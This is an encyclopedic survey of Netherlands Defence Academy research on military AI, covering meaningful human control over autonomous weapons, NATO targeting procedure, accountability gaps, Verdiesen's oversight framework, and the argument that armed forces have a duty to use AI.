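# The Netherlands Defence Academy's research on military AI and autonomous weapons

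## The academy, its researchers and the question of human control

The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) educates the officers of the Dutch armed forces in Breda and Den Helder, and has a research faculty. Over the past decade, some of its lawyers, ethicists and data scientists, together with officers and academics close to them, have debated military AI, above all weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each one. Their positions are their own and not the academy's.

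The Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA) combines older officer-training schools. The Royal Netherlands Military Academy has occupied the Castle of Breda since 1828 and trains officers for the army, the air force and, since 2001, the military police. It became part of the new NLDA on 2 September 2005, according to NATO Defense College's *Visit by the Royal Netherlands Military Academy to NDC* (2009). The NLDA also includes the Royal Naval College in Den Helder, which trains naval officers. The Faculty of Military Sciences has a site in each town, according to the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Contact* page.

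The faculty does the academic work. The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Research and education* page lists strategy, operations, defence economics, leadership, ethics and logistics among the faculty's subjects. The academy offers an English-language master's degree in Military Strategic Studies and postgraduate training for the armed forces' legal service. The academy's research also has practical aims, which AcademicTransfer's recruitment profile, *Netherlands Defence Academy (NLDA)*, lists as expertise, innovation and policy advice.

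### A university faculty inside a ministry

Dutch law requires a body separate from the state to provide accredited academic education. The academy belongs to the Ministry of Defence, so in 2011 the ministry set up a foundation to take formal responsibility for the faculty's teaching and research. The minister's answers to MPs, in the Tweede Kamer's *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA* (2011), show that this separation is limited. The statutes guarantee scientific independence, but the foundation started with a subsidy of only €20,000 a year, enough for travel costs and attendance fees, while the ministry supplied the staff and buildings free of charge. The minister approves new board members, the annual budget and any change to the statutes, and can open an inquiry into the foundation at any time. The academy's commandant sits on the board, and the dean of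 the faculty advises it but has no vote.

The minister called this minimal involvement, while the Dutch Court of Audit described it as a hybrid that required constant alertness about who was acting in which role. Civilian universities also depend on state funding, but they do not usually study the ministry that provides it.

Hachchi and Hennis-Plasschaert (2015), in *Vragen van het lid Hachchi (D66) aan de Minister van Defensie*, disagreed about an instruction that required defence personnel to show outside publications to the ministry's communications directorate beforehand. Wassila Hachchi, an MP, asked whether soldiers, who tend to respect authority, would feel free to ignore the directorate's advice. Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, then defence minister, replied that the advice was non-binding and was meant to catch operational and security risks. She cited two opposing articles in the *Militair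 Rechtelijk Tijdschrift*, a military law journal, as proof that staff argued freely. Those articles are some evidence of that, but staff may have dropped others, and nobody can count these because the directorate kept no record of its advice.

The faculty has since moved closer to the civilian universities. Hennis-Plasschaert (2015), in *Oprichting Stichting Wetenschappelijk Onderwijs en Onderzoek NLDA*, announced that she would open the faculty to research grants from outside the ministry, partly to win wider scientific recognition. In March 2026 the faculty joined the network of Universities of the Netherlands, the universities' association. That September the association and the ministry signed a letter of intent to work together more often. Belleman (2026), in *Universiteiten willen nog meer samenwerken met Defensie*, described this as sensitive because open research sometimes conflicts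 with the secrecy that Defence can demand. In *Onderwijs en onderzoek voor oorlogsvoorbereiding. Waar is het vraagteken?*, written for a student union and a campaign against the arms trade, Könning and Akkerman (2026) treat the faculty's new membership as one sign of a militarisation of higher education that has had little fundamental debate.

Academy scholars who argue for or against military AI work for the ministry, which is also a likely buyer of the technology. None of this shows that the ministry has distorted any particular finding.

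### The people who work on AI

Roy Lindelauf is the best-known data scientist among them. He flew Apache helicopters for the Royal Netherlands Air Force and earned master's degrees in aerospace engineering and applied mathematics at Delft. His doctorate, completed in 2011, used game theory and network analysis to study covert networks. *GC REAIM Expert*, a profile by the Hague think tank HCSS, says he holds chairs in data science at the NLDA and in data science, safety and security at Tilburg University. Universiteit Leiden (2023) listed both in December 2023. If *Rate My Professor Roy Lindelauf* on the careers site Academic Jobs is right, the Ministry of Defence subsidises the Tilburg chair for five years from June 2023. Tilburg University's *Roy Lindelauf* page lists him as an expert member, from February 2024 to June 2026, of the global commission linked to the REAIM summits on military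 AI.

Lindelauf also leads the Data Science Centre of Excellence (DSCE), which he helped found with the faculty and the ministry's chief information office. The centre researches data science and AI for defence and develops courses.

The Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2022) published an invented case, with comments by Lindelauf, that shows the kind of tools that interest him. In it, a NATO mission is working in "country X", where terrorist groups are active. An algorithm analyses 770 social, political and economic variables gathered over ten years and produces rules. One rule is that an attack becomes very likely if a group has lost no more than four leaders and receives money from abroad. A human expert turns the rules into policy options. Another program scores 70,000 people and businesses around a port for suspicious behaviour and returns a hundred names. Special forces then make arrests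 and find explosives.

Lindelauf said that all the models already existed in the academic world, and wondered whether anyone could simply use them "without any caveats". One reason for caveats is that even if the plot had a dozen members and the program listed all of them, 88 of the hundred names would belong to people outside the plot.

Herwin Meerveld is a serving officer. A Tilburg University page stored in May 2024 describes him as a doctoral candidate with a master's degree in war studies who works at the centre on data science for strategic military decisions. An undated DSCE conference page lists him as a lieutenant colonel and the centre's coordinator. It also lists Mark Patrick Roeling, assistant professor of data science at the NLDA. Meerveld and Lindelauf are both affiliated with the academy and Tilburg, and they have published together on the subject in *Data Science in Military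 Decision-Making*.

Peter Pijpers, an army colonel whose work combines law and data, is associate professor of cyber operations at the academy and a researcher at the Amsterdam Centre for International Law.

Research in ethics and behavioural science has been harder to pursue. The faculty advertises leadership and ethics as specialities, but two of its scholars told parliament that they had little room to study them. Kramer (2018), in *Notitie ten behoeve van Rondetafelgesprek Defensienota 2018*, repeated a complaint made the previous December by Professor Verweij, who held an ethics post at both Radboud University and the NLDA. The neglected subjects included legitimacy, integrity, leadership and "system safety", which was Eric-Hans Kramer's own field as an associate professor. Both scholars were asking for research time, which is a reason to discount their complaint somewhat, and it is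 now eight years old. Outside money has since helped to pay for work on such questions, including through the ELSA Lab Defence, a research consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI.

### What officers learn, and where the research appears

Lindelauf has built bachelor's and master's courses at the academy in game theory, network analysis, statistics and intelligence analysis. In *Leveraging Data Science for Defence in the Digital Age*, Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf (2024) also list a masterclass in cyber and data science, an online module that explains what algorithms and AI are, and a "Data" course with parts on ethics, military decisions and intelligence. The list comes from a chapter whose co-author runs the centre responsible for much of this teaching. It does not show how much graduating officers understand about the ways a targeting algorithm can fail,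 which becomes important below.

Staff publish in international journals, in the professional journal *Militaire Spectator* and in the faculty's yearbook, the *Netherlands Annual Review of Military Studies* (NL ARMS). The 2022 edition, *Towards a Data-Driven Military* (Pijpers, Voskuijl and Beeres, 2023), took data as its theme and brought together work on military technology, war and the management of armed forces. Much of the applied work has little to do with autonomous weapons.

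One chapter, by Anna Vriend, Wieger Tiddens and Relinde Jurrius, concerns predictive maintenance for the Royal Netherlands Navy, or estimating when a part will fail so that the crew can replace it in time. A small navy has few ships and so few failures to learn from. Outside companies may hold useful records on similar equipment, but neither they nor the navy will readily share data, since a warship's engine hours give some indication of where it has been. The chapter is about federated learning, a technique for this kind of problem. Usually, each party trains a copy of the same model on its own records and sends only the resulting numerical settings to a coordinator. The coordinator averages these, typically giving more weight to parties with more data, and returns the combined model for another round. The settings can still leak some information about the raw records.

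A second naval chapter applies algorithms for the generalised travelling salesman problem. The ordinary version is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the generalised version, the cities are grouped, and the route has to include only one from each group. This could suit a patrol at sea, where a ship can often inspect an area from any of several positions. Lindelauf, Herman Monsuur and Mark Voskuijl contributed a chapter on planning military helicopter flights. In work of this kind, the computer proposes a route or a repair date, and a person can review the proposal before anyone acts on it.

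### Weapons that select their own targets

There may be no such pause with a weapon. The Dutch army has already sent an infantry platoon with unmanned combat vehicles to Lithuania for experiments. Heineken-van Dooren and Lindelauf see a practical reason for letting unmanned systems act alone, because an enemy can jam the link to the operator.

The usual Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a joint report by the government's advisory bodies on international affairs (AIV) and public international law (CAVV). The report defines it as a weapon that, "without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching certain predefined ...", after a human has decided to deploy it on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack after launch. The definition concerns only the selection and attack of targets, so refuelling itself does not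 make a drone an autonomous weapon.

The condition about stopping narrows the category a good deal. Israel's Harpy meets it. The aircraft searches a set area for a set time and attacks enemy radars that fit its program, and its operators know what kind of target it will hit but not which one. The Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch frigates against incoming missiles, also chooses its own targets, but it falls outside the definition because a supervisor can shut it down, even though AIV and CAVV concede that the supervisor may be too slow to prevent a wrong engagement. Without the condition, the Goalkeeper would count as autonomous, and some disagreements about banning autonomous weapons are about whether the definition should include this condition.

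AIV and CAVV point out that the common question of whether a human is "in the loop" could refer to two loops. The narrow loop is the weapon's cycle of selecting and engaging a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, the six-phase NATO procedure that runs from a commander's objectives to the assessment of the strike. Humans can be absent from the narrow loop and still decide, in the wider one, what type of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long. They then make the decision to use force earlier, when they deploy and activate the weapon.

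Meaningful human control is the name for what people want to preserve. It has no agreed definition. AIV and CAVV adopted a minimum version from the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and its users have proper training.

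An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, knowing nothing else, fails this test, but a pilot who fires at an aircraft visible only on instruments can pass it. Campaigners at the International Committee for Robot Arms Control went further and asked that commanders have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack quickly. AIV and CAVV thought this unrealistic, because people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target since the days of the catapult. The comparison is fair but limited, because an autonomous weapon, unlike a catapult stone, can spend hours searching for a target. The two bodies accept that control weakens as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area or in a place that changes quickly. They cite an example from the British organisation Article 36, in which a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape might attack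 a school bus in a town.

The legal purpose of human control is compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate.

*Distinction* means that attackers may direct attacks only at military targets, not at civilians or civilian objects. They may not attack when there is serious doubt about what someone or something is. Recognising a tank or a warship is comparatively easy, but it is much harder to tell a fighter from a civilian firing into the air at a wedding, or to notice that a soldier has surrendered.

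*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude in good faith from the information available at the time. Applying it requires someone to judge the target's military value as well as estimate the likely casualties.

*Precautions* are the duties, before and during an attack, to check the target, choose a weapon and a time that will keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where possible, and suspend or cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

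In 2015 AIV and CAVV expected that no weapon would be able to apply these rules by itself for at least ten years. That period ended in October 2025, and the forecast predates the modern AI boom, so it is weak evidence now. Their legal argument has held up better. The rules are the same whether a person or a machine selects the target, and weighing military advantage is partly a subjective judgement, so better sensors would not settle it.

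For AIV and CAVV, people exercise control mainly in the wider loop, through procedures that armed forces already have. Two disputes run through the Dutch work. One is whether those procedures keep people in control when the weapon may reach its target long after the last human decision and in circumstances nobody foresaw. The other is whether armed forces are wrong not to use AI. *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, a 2023 article by Meerveld, Lindelauf and two co-authors, argues that they are.

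## Whether military procedure keeps humans in control of autonomous weapons

*NATO's targeting process* (Mark Roorda, 2015) argues that no rule of international humanitarian law requires an autonomous weapon itself to distinguish fighters from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Most legal objections to these weapons start from their inability to do so. According to the paper, the law requires that an attack hit only lawful targets and cause no excessive civilian harm, whether this is achieved by a sophisticated weapon or by using a crude one where the risk of unlawful harm is low. People can make the necessary judgements before launch, through NATO's existing targeting procedure.

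Roorda was close to the NLDA, although the University of Amsterdam's catalogue entry for *NATO's targeting process* lists only the university's law faculty as his affiliation. He thanks Terry Gill and Paul Ducheine, who both held chairs at the academy, and was writing a history of air targeting with Frans Osinga, then its professor of war studies.

### One strike in six phases

The process starts above the military, in the North Atlantic Council, where member states take NATO's political decisions. The Council sets broad goals and approves sets of targets, such as ground forces or military supplies. The operation's commander needs the Council's permission to go beyond them.

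In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof describes the same six phases as Roorda. She was a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners for research that the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned. She found that in practice the phases overlap and staff move back and forth between them.

In a hypothetical case, rocket launchers in an abandoned quarry are firing at a NATO-held port. The staff are considering using a small armed drone that circles over an area and dives on any vehicle with the launcher's shape and heat.

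1. **Goals.** The staff turn "protect the port" into a concrete effect, which is to put the launchers out of action within two days. They may plan violent effects only against military targets.
2. **Target development.** Analysts study the launchers, check the intelligence, and confirm that an attack would fit the law and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. This is the main judgement on distinction. If hitting an ammunition store beside a village would stop the rockets equally well, the law obliges them to prefer the quarry.
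3. **Capabilities.** Specialists compare the drone with artillery and a guided bomb, and estimate the civilian harm from each. They reject any weapon likely to cause excessive harm, and may reject an acceptable one if another would cause less.
4. **Decision and assignment.** The commander sets the expected civilian harm against the value of silencing the launchers, which is the proportionality judgement. The commander then picks the drone and gives the job to a unit, with conditions: only the quarry, only at night, for at most twenty minutes.
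5. **Planning and execution.** The unit goes through the same steps in more detail, for instance by watching when people use the quarry road. Someone then launches the drone, or calls off the attack because scrap collectors have just driven in. These are the last precautions.
6. **Assessment.** Staff find out whether the launchers are wrecked and whether the attack hurt anyone else, and adjust the next round of planning.

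Roorda thinks the most important decision is the one after which nobody can influence the violence. A soldier firing a rifle makes it when pulling the trigger, while operators who can reprogram a cruise missile in flight make it well after launch. For the quarry drone, the decision comes at launch, perhaps twenty minutes before anything explodes.

Whoever makes that decision needs to know the present situation, how it may change before the weapon strikes, how the weapon will behave, how good the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. Anyone who is not convinced that the result will be lawful has to postpone or cancel the attack. Planners can also reduce the doubt by shrinking the area, shortening the flight, cordoning off the site, warning civilians, or restricting the weapon to targets that don't resemble anything civilian.

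He points out that a commander may therefore confine a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because it is harder to predict what millions of lines of code will do.

Proportionality is the hardest of these judgements to hand to a machine. The Dutch lawyer Jeroen van den Boogaard, who later wrote with Roorda about human control, concluded in his 2015 article *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* that such weapons cannot assess proportionality on their own at the operational or strategic level. In the quarry case, the acceptable risk to civilians depends on how much the port matters to the campaign, and the drone's camera records nothing relevant to that.

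This supports Roorda's division of labour, in which people make the judgement of value beforehand. But that judgement can become outdated. If the port's defenders withdraw while the drone is circling, destroying the launchers may no longer be worth the risk the commander accepted.

### Targets that nobody has examined

The quarry is an easy case, because the staff know where the launchers are and have time to plan. NATO calls this deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear unexpectedly, or that staff know to be somewhere in the area but have not yet found or studied.

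*What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), by Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples Federico II, criticises the "wider loop" approach, which relies on planning to keep humans in control. Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, attribute this approach to the Dutch government, citing Roorda and Ekelhof as well as the AIV and CAVV report. They accept that it has some use when planners know that a target exists and where it is, but call it "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity.

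They think the problem is worse among civilians, because the state still owes them a duty of care but has given up the means to act on it once the weapon is in the air. Like the AIV and CAVV, they think the problem grows the longer a weapon loiters.

If the launchers leave the quarry and the drone has to search farmland for six hours, nobody will have looked at the particular vehicle it hits or at who is standing next to it. This complicates Roorda's argument, because by his own account of NATO doctrine, dynamic targeting requires staff to gather more information about the specific target and someone with authority to approve the attack. A drone that searches for targets by type skips that step, unless approving "launchers of this type" in advance counts as approving each one.

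Roorda's chapter predates the objection by four years but partly answers it. His safeguards include limits on operations that lead to dynamic targeting, on the size of the area, and on the time between decision and effect. A commander who cannot foresee who will be near the launcher should not launch. If commanders took this test seriously, it would rule out many of the flights that worry Amoroso and Tamburrini. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to trust the commander to apply it.

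Amoroso and Tamburrini would rather have states agree on rules. By default, a person would choose every target, possibly from a computer's suggestions. States could allow exceptions:

- A program could choose and a person approve, if planners already know the targets or a person has confirmed that no civilians are present.
- A person could merely supervise, with a veto, when the weapon defends an occupied site or vehicle against incoming fire. The American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome are examples.
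- No exception would cover a weapon that attacks on the basis of goals set at launch, without further human involvement.

Under these rules, a person would have to approve the dive even on the twenty-minute quarry flight. Approval requires a working link to the drone, which an enemy can jam, and a drone that lost contact would have to abandon the attack. That is a military disadvantage, though it may be worth accepting in a place full of civilians.

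Ekelhof replies differently, arguing that critics overestimate how much control people have over ordinary air strikes. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog that does not represent its official position, she follows an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies to within range. A computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot never needs to see the target, gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. On a dynamic mission, the pilot may not even know what type of target it is. Control is instead spread over the many people who developed the target, estimated the harm and approved the strike.

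This is good evidence against judging human control by whoever presses the button. It is weaker as a defence of a weapon that searches for its targets, because other people had examined that particular compound, which could not move. Ekelhof's post adds that the same doctrine applies to dynamic targeting, but there too somebody normally identifies a particular target before the attack.

Some of Ekelhof's findings also count against relying on procedure. Working out how an enemy's forces or fuel supply fit together can take many months. NATO's formal process begins only when the Council decides to intervene, and preparing targets in a country during peacetime is politically sensitive. Individual members can do some of this work nationally, but without it forces might run out of prepared targets within days or weeks and have to react to whatever appears. A Pentagon analyst told her that the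 process would start far too late for an emergency such as a surprise invasion of the Baltic states. Careful planning could therefore be scarcest in the kind of war where commanders most want weapons that can find and attack targets on their own.

The planning itself is also changing. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Armed forces seemed to be introducing autonomous software in that branch first. Roorda dismissed the idea of machines taking over the entire process as disturbing but unrealistic, but his argument can weaken even if they take over only part of it. If software proposes the launchers as targets and estimates the civilian harm, the people in phases 2 and 3 may be approving results they have no time to check. Ekelhof thinks such tools could increase human control by giving staff a better picture of the battlefield, or could lead to an unacceptable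 loss of control.

### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the scrap collectors arrive just after launch, and the drone kills them. Amoroso and Tamburrini list the people who might be responsible: the commander, the operators, the manufacturer, the programmers, and the officials who reviewed the weapon. Each could say that their role was limited and that the machine behaved unpredictably. A conviction for an international crime requires a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. If none of them had one, there is an accountability gap, because nobody is guilty even if the same act by a soldier would have been a crime.

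Roorda answers that a human decides to launch the weapon and is therefore responsible. Under NATO doctrine, people are judged by what was reasonable at the time, but recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are no excuse. Roorda regards any remaining problem as one for criminal law in general, not one specific to these weapons.

That deals well with a careless commander, but less well with cases where everyone took reasonable care and the drone still did something nobody expected. There may be no crime in such a case, but someone should still explain the incident to a body that can question the explanation.

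### Verdiesen's nine kinds of control

*Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), by Ilse Verdiesen, is based on this wider sense of accountability. Verdiesen, an army officer who served in Bosnia and Afghanistan, wrote the thesis for a part-time doctorate at Delft University of Technology, not as part of an NLDA project. The Royal Netherlands Army supported her doctorate but left her free to do independent research.

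She argues that meaningful human control is not enough, partly because most accounts of it focus on one operator and one machine. Her Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework adds the institutions around them. Its three layers and three periods form nine blocks. She then filled in the blocks with the instruments the Dutch armed forces use for conventional weapons.

| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
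|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance:** institutions supervise | **1.** Mission mandate from the UN or NATO, which sets the tasks but not the use of particular weapons | **2.** Targeting process | **3.** Evaluation for parliament, and sometimes a second review five years later |
| **Socio-technical:** people direct the weapon | **4.** Rules of engagement, command relationships and area of responsibility | **5.** Forward air controller, who can keep a tighter or looser hold on the release of a weapon | **6.** After action report on each use of a weapon, sent through the military police to the public prosecution service |
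| **Technical:** the weapon's own workings | **7.** Weapon control status, which sets the level of control over the weapon | **8.** Feedback that steers some guided missiles (most weapons have none after launch) | **9.** Battle damage assessment |

The blocks depend on one another. The mandate shapes the rules of engagement, which limit the weapon's possible settings. Afterwards, the damage assessment goes into the after action report, and those reports should inform the review of the mission. The review often doesn't inform the next mandate, because the review is done nationally while the UN or NATO writes the mandate.

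Verdiesen finds two gaps during the deployment of an autonomous weapon. The first is in block 5, where people set the weapon's goal, but the weapon selects its own actions to reach it and no forward air controller can hold it back. The second is in block 2, where she counts the targeting process as oversight, but the armed forces run it themselves and no independent institution monitors it.

She disagrees with Roorda on this point. He holds that planning followed by a human decision to launch counts as control. She agrees that existing instruments can limit where, when and for how long a weapon operates, but without an outside monitor, investigators have no independent way to confirm afterwards what happened during the attack.

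The gap in block 5, a lack of ongoing control over fully autonomous weapons, follows from the definition she uses. Under that definition, from the AIV and CAVV, nobody can stop such a weapon's attack after launch. The warning that supervisors may be unable to keep up with partly autonomous weapons is more useful.

The more interesting gap is Block 2, the lack of independent monitoring during an attack. It also exists for conventional weapons, since no independent body monitors an F-16 strike either. An outside monitor could not recall the drone, but it could preserve evidence, which would help close the accountability gap. Verdiesen suggests that the committees that review the legality of new weapons could act on the lessons afterwards, but does not say which institution would monitor the attack.

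To fill the gaps, she uses the Glass Box, a method by Andrea Aler Tubella and colleagues. Its users translate a value into norms, and the norms into testable requirements. They then check the system's inputs and outputs, without needing access to its software.

She uses an invented attack on three people behind a rock to illustrate how this could lead to corrections. The weapon may fire if facial recognition is at least 99% confident that they are enemy fighters. A review finds that the scores were 97%, 100% and 100%. The software had used the average, 99%, so the weapon fired even though one person's score was too low. An audit traces the mistake to the technical requirements, which engineers can change before the next mission. The example illustrates accountability well, but the correction comes only after the weapon has fired on the person who scored 97%.

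### Twelve experts and a simulated drone

Verdiesen invited 33 experts to an online exercise to find out which values matter to them. Fourteen took part, in two groups, and twelve gave usable answers. They came from the Ministry of Defence, research, policy, industry and a campaigning organisation, and about a fifth were military personnel.

They read about an armed drone that protects soldiers clearing a road of bombs and detects movement behind a rock. They ranked six options for what should happen next, discussed the values at stake, and ranked the options again. The first ranking, from most to least acceptable, was:

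1. The drone recognises weapons and only warns the soldiers.
2. It recognises weapons and asks permission to attack.
3. It identifies the people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and asks permission.
4. It recognises weapons and attacks automatically.
5. It identifies the people by their faces, with 99% confidence, and attacks automatically.
6. None of these options is acceptable.

After the discussion, the fourth and fifth options changed places. Verdiesen concludes that talking about values changes what people find acceptable, but the evidence for this is weak. Most participants said they had not changed their order or had not meant to, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion. With twelve people, a single swap could easily be chance.

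In both rounds, the group ranked every option that left the decision to a person above both automatic attacks. Even so, it ranked outright rejection last. That may be partly because soldiers were under threat in the scenario. In addition, 19 of the people invited did not take part.

Participants in the discussion also disagreed about the 99% figure. Military participants took it as a sign of greater reliability, while a computer vision expert thought it was too uncertain and made the system harder to understand. The disagreement matters for Roorda's argument, which depends on commanders knowing how a weapon will behave.

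Verdiesen's other test was a computer simulation of the procedures before and after a drone flight. She built it with Coloured Petri Nets, diagrams in which tokens move from one state to the next when the right conditions hold. Before take-off, the model checks for a map and suitable weather. It also checks that planners know the limits of the mission area, the restricted zone and the electronic warfare area. If something is missing, the process loops back until someone supplies it. A commander can approve the flight only after these checks are complete. After the flight, staff compare the route with the same limits and record any violation in a debriefing report.

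The simulated drone is unarmed because some of the researchers were uncomfortable with modelling a weapon. No one monitors it in flight, because the model is built on the assumption that communication is impossible. The simulation therefore leaves both gaps that Verdiesen found unresolved. It shows, unsurprisingly, that people can write down limits beforehand and check them later.

She acknowledges that neither the simulation nor the framework has been rigorously validated, and that she applied them only to aerial systems. The limits in the model are also simple to check, because they are lines on a map that a drone has either crossed or not. Proportionality has no such clear line, and she leaves vaguer norms to later research.

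## Whether armed forces have a duty to use AI

Roorda and Verdiesen disagree about how people can control a weapon, but both are concerned with the harm a machine might do. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, argue that armed forces can also do harm by leaving machines out. Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf wrote the six-page article at the Data Science Centre of Excellence, with two co-authors from Tilburg University. They do not defend autonomous weapons, and they cite the view that using them is illegal and immoral. Their subject is the planning that comes before an attack, in which AI would advise people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

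1. Military planning involves a great deal of manual work, which is slow and prone to bias.
2. AI can support people at every step of that work and make the result faster and better.
3. Without that support, soldiers and civilians may face greater risks.
4. Ignoring what AI can do is therefore irresponsible and unethical.

The argument is consequentialist, meaning that a choice is right or wrong because of its results. Most of the article's detail supports the first two premises. One bias is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information received. Helicopter crews choosing battle positions, for example, may stick too closely to an initial list of good ones. Intelligence analysts can fall into groupthink. Both problems get worse with more data and less time.

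### From mission to orders

The military decision-making process is the procedure by which a staff turns a mission into orders. The US Army version has seven steps. Suppose a brigade has to secure a river crossing:

1. **Receipt of mission.** The staff receive the task and collect maps, reports and the commander's first guidance.
2. **Mission analysis.** They work out what the task requires and study the terrain and the enemy.
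3. **Course of action development.** They draw up several ways to take the crossing.
4. **Course of action analysis.** They play each plan through against the enemy's likely responses, which is a form of wargaming.
5. **Course of action comparison.** They weigh the plans against one another.
6. **Course of action approval.** The commander chooses one.
7. **Orders.** The staff write and send the orders, and hand over to the people who will carry them out.

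Terrain analysis is the simplest of the article's examples. Software could compare routes to the river and work out where the enemy would have a clear view of them. This would help the staff improve their own plans and predict the enemy's.

Using AI for target system analysis, the slow work of finding weak points in an enemy's forces or supplies, is more ambitious. One program could recognise objects in satellite images, and another could use the results to predict where enemy troops will gather. Any object the first program misidentifies would distort the second's predictions.

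In wargaming, AI could help players understand how an opponent sees the situation. The article also suggests sensors that detect when an officer is overloaded or daydreaming, and a tool that sports teams use to choose their line-ups.

The four authors sort the debate about responsible AI into quadrants:

| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Handling highly complex tasks | Bias, limited attention, slow manual work |
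| **Machine** | Large memory, fast analysis, simulations on any scale | Built-in assumptions, and bias learned from past human decisions |

The researchers think the debate has focused too much on the weaknesses of machines and on the moment of attack. They want it to cover the strengths and weaknesses of both humans and machines at every step. This is a fair request, since a comparison that lists only the machine's faults will always favour the human.

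### How much the argument proves

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its conclusion. It is hard to object to the claim that armed forces shouldn't *ignore* AI, because a force could meet that duty by studying a tool carefully and then rejecting it. A duty to *use* AI also requires that the tool prevent more mistakes than it introduces and do better than alternatives such as more analysts or more time.

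If someone could prove that a particular software tool reliably finds civilians whom analysts miss, the legal duty to take precautions would be a strong argument for using it.

The evidence would have to be specific to each tool. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that people should stop debating military AI in general and name the systems they mean, because an objection to one system may not apply to another. They list the 2023 article among the notable exceptions to the usual vagueness. It does describe many specific uses, but its conclusion is about "AI" in general. Evidence that software plots good routes is little help in deciding whether software should nominate people as targets. Since the 2023 article, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) have argued in *Context is Everything* for fitting principles of responsible AI to particular military contexts.

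Schraagen (2024), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, expects armed forces mostly to add AI to systems they already have. If so, few will face a single choice between using AI and refusing it. Tilburg University's undated page for *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* lists six citations in the academic database Scopus.

### Whether staffs with AI make fewer mistakes

Meerveld and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they acknowledge that researchers have largely neglected data science at the higher levels of command. A good test would give the same operation to comparable staffs, only some of which had the software. Assessors who didn't know which staffs had it would count the mistakes, especially those that endangered civilians or the staff's own troops. The test would also have to include some wrong advice from the software, to see whether the staffs noticed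 it.

The US Air Force has come fairly close to this with a series of experiments called DASH. In the third, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft away from a damaged base. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's article for the Air Force, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best program's courses of action were viable.

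The comparison favoured the software in several ways. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), John Ohlund, the colonel in charge, said that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The people and the programs all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the best programs retained but people forgot. The company behind the winning program had also cleaned up all the data for it beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

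The comparison is also between the best program, at 97%, and people in general, at 48%. It sets software against people, whereas the 2023 article is about people who use software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the machine's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. This fits the article's idea of AI as support, but it is one person's impression.

Speed alone is weaker evidence for a duty to use AI. In the second DASH experiment, in August 2025, machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Someone still has to pick out the good ones, and Breaking Defense notes that planning software made subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

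Speed also changes how much force an army can use. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data and helps identify targets. With it, twenty people in one US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, software of this kind helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

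This complicates the third premise, about risk. If software halves the share of strikes that go wrong but allows five times as many strikes, two and a half times as many will go wrong. A faster campaign may end the war sooner, as a defender of the argument could reply, but an experiment on planning errors cannot test whether it would.

### Language models in wargames

Meerveld has since tested the part of the argument about wargaming. According to Montessori (2024) in *Militaire Spectator*, Dutch officers wargame in their senior training and whenever they analyse courses of action. But armed forces have tended to cut back on wargaming after periods of heavy use, and lost expertise as a result.

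*Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026) concerns this shortage. Meerveld and co-authors worked with wargaming experts to compare human and language model texts for wargaming tasks from preparation onwards. The model, with minimal training, matched or beat the human texts on every task where a comparison was possible.

The result supports a narrow version of the duty argument, in which a staff that cannot find a wargaming expert might do well to let a model draft the material. The authors also expect that more wargaming will improve human decisions. That is plausible, but a well-written scenario can still teach the wrong lesson, and the study compared texts rather than the decisions that followed.

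*From Strategy to Code* describes how NATO's Joint Warfare Centre tried using language models to run a wargame rather than write one. The models told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. They followed the rules much better once the staff gave them the rules in a structured format.

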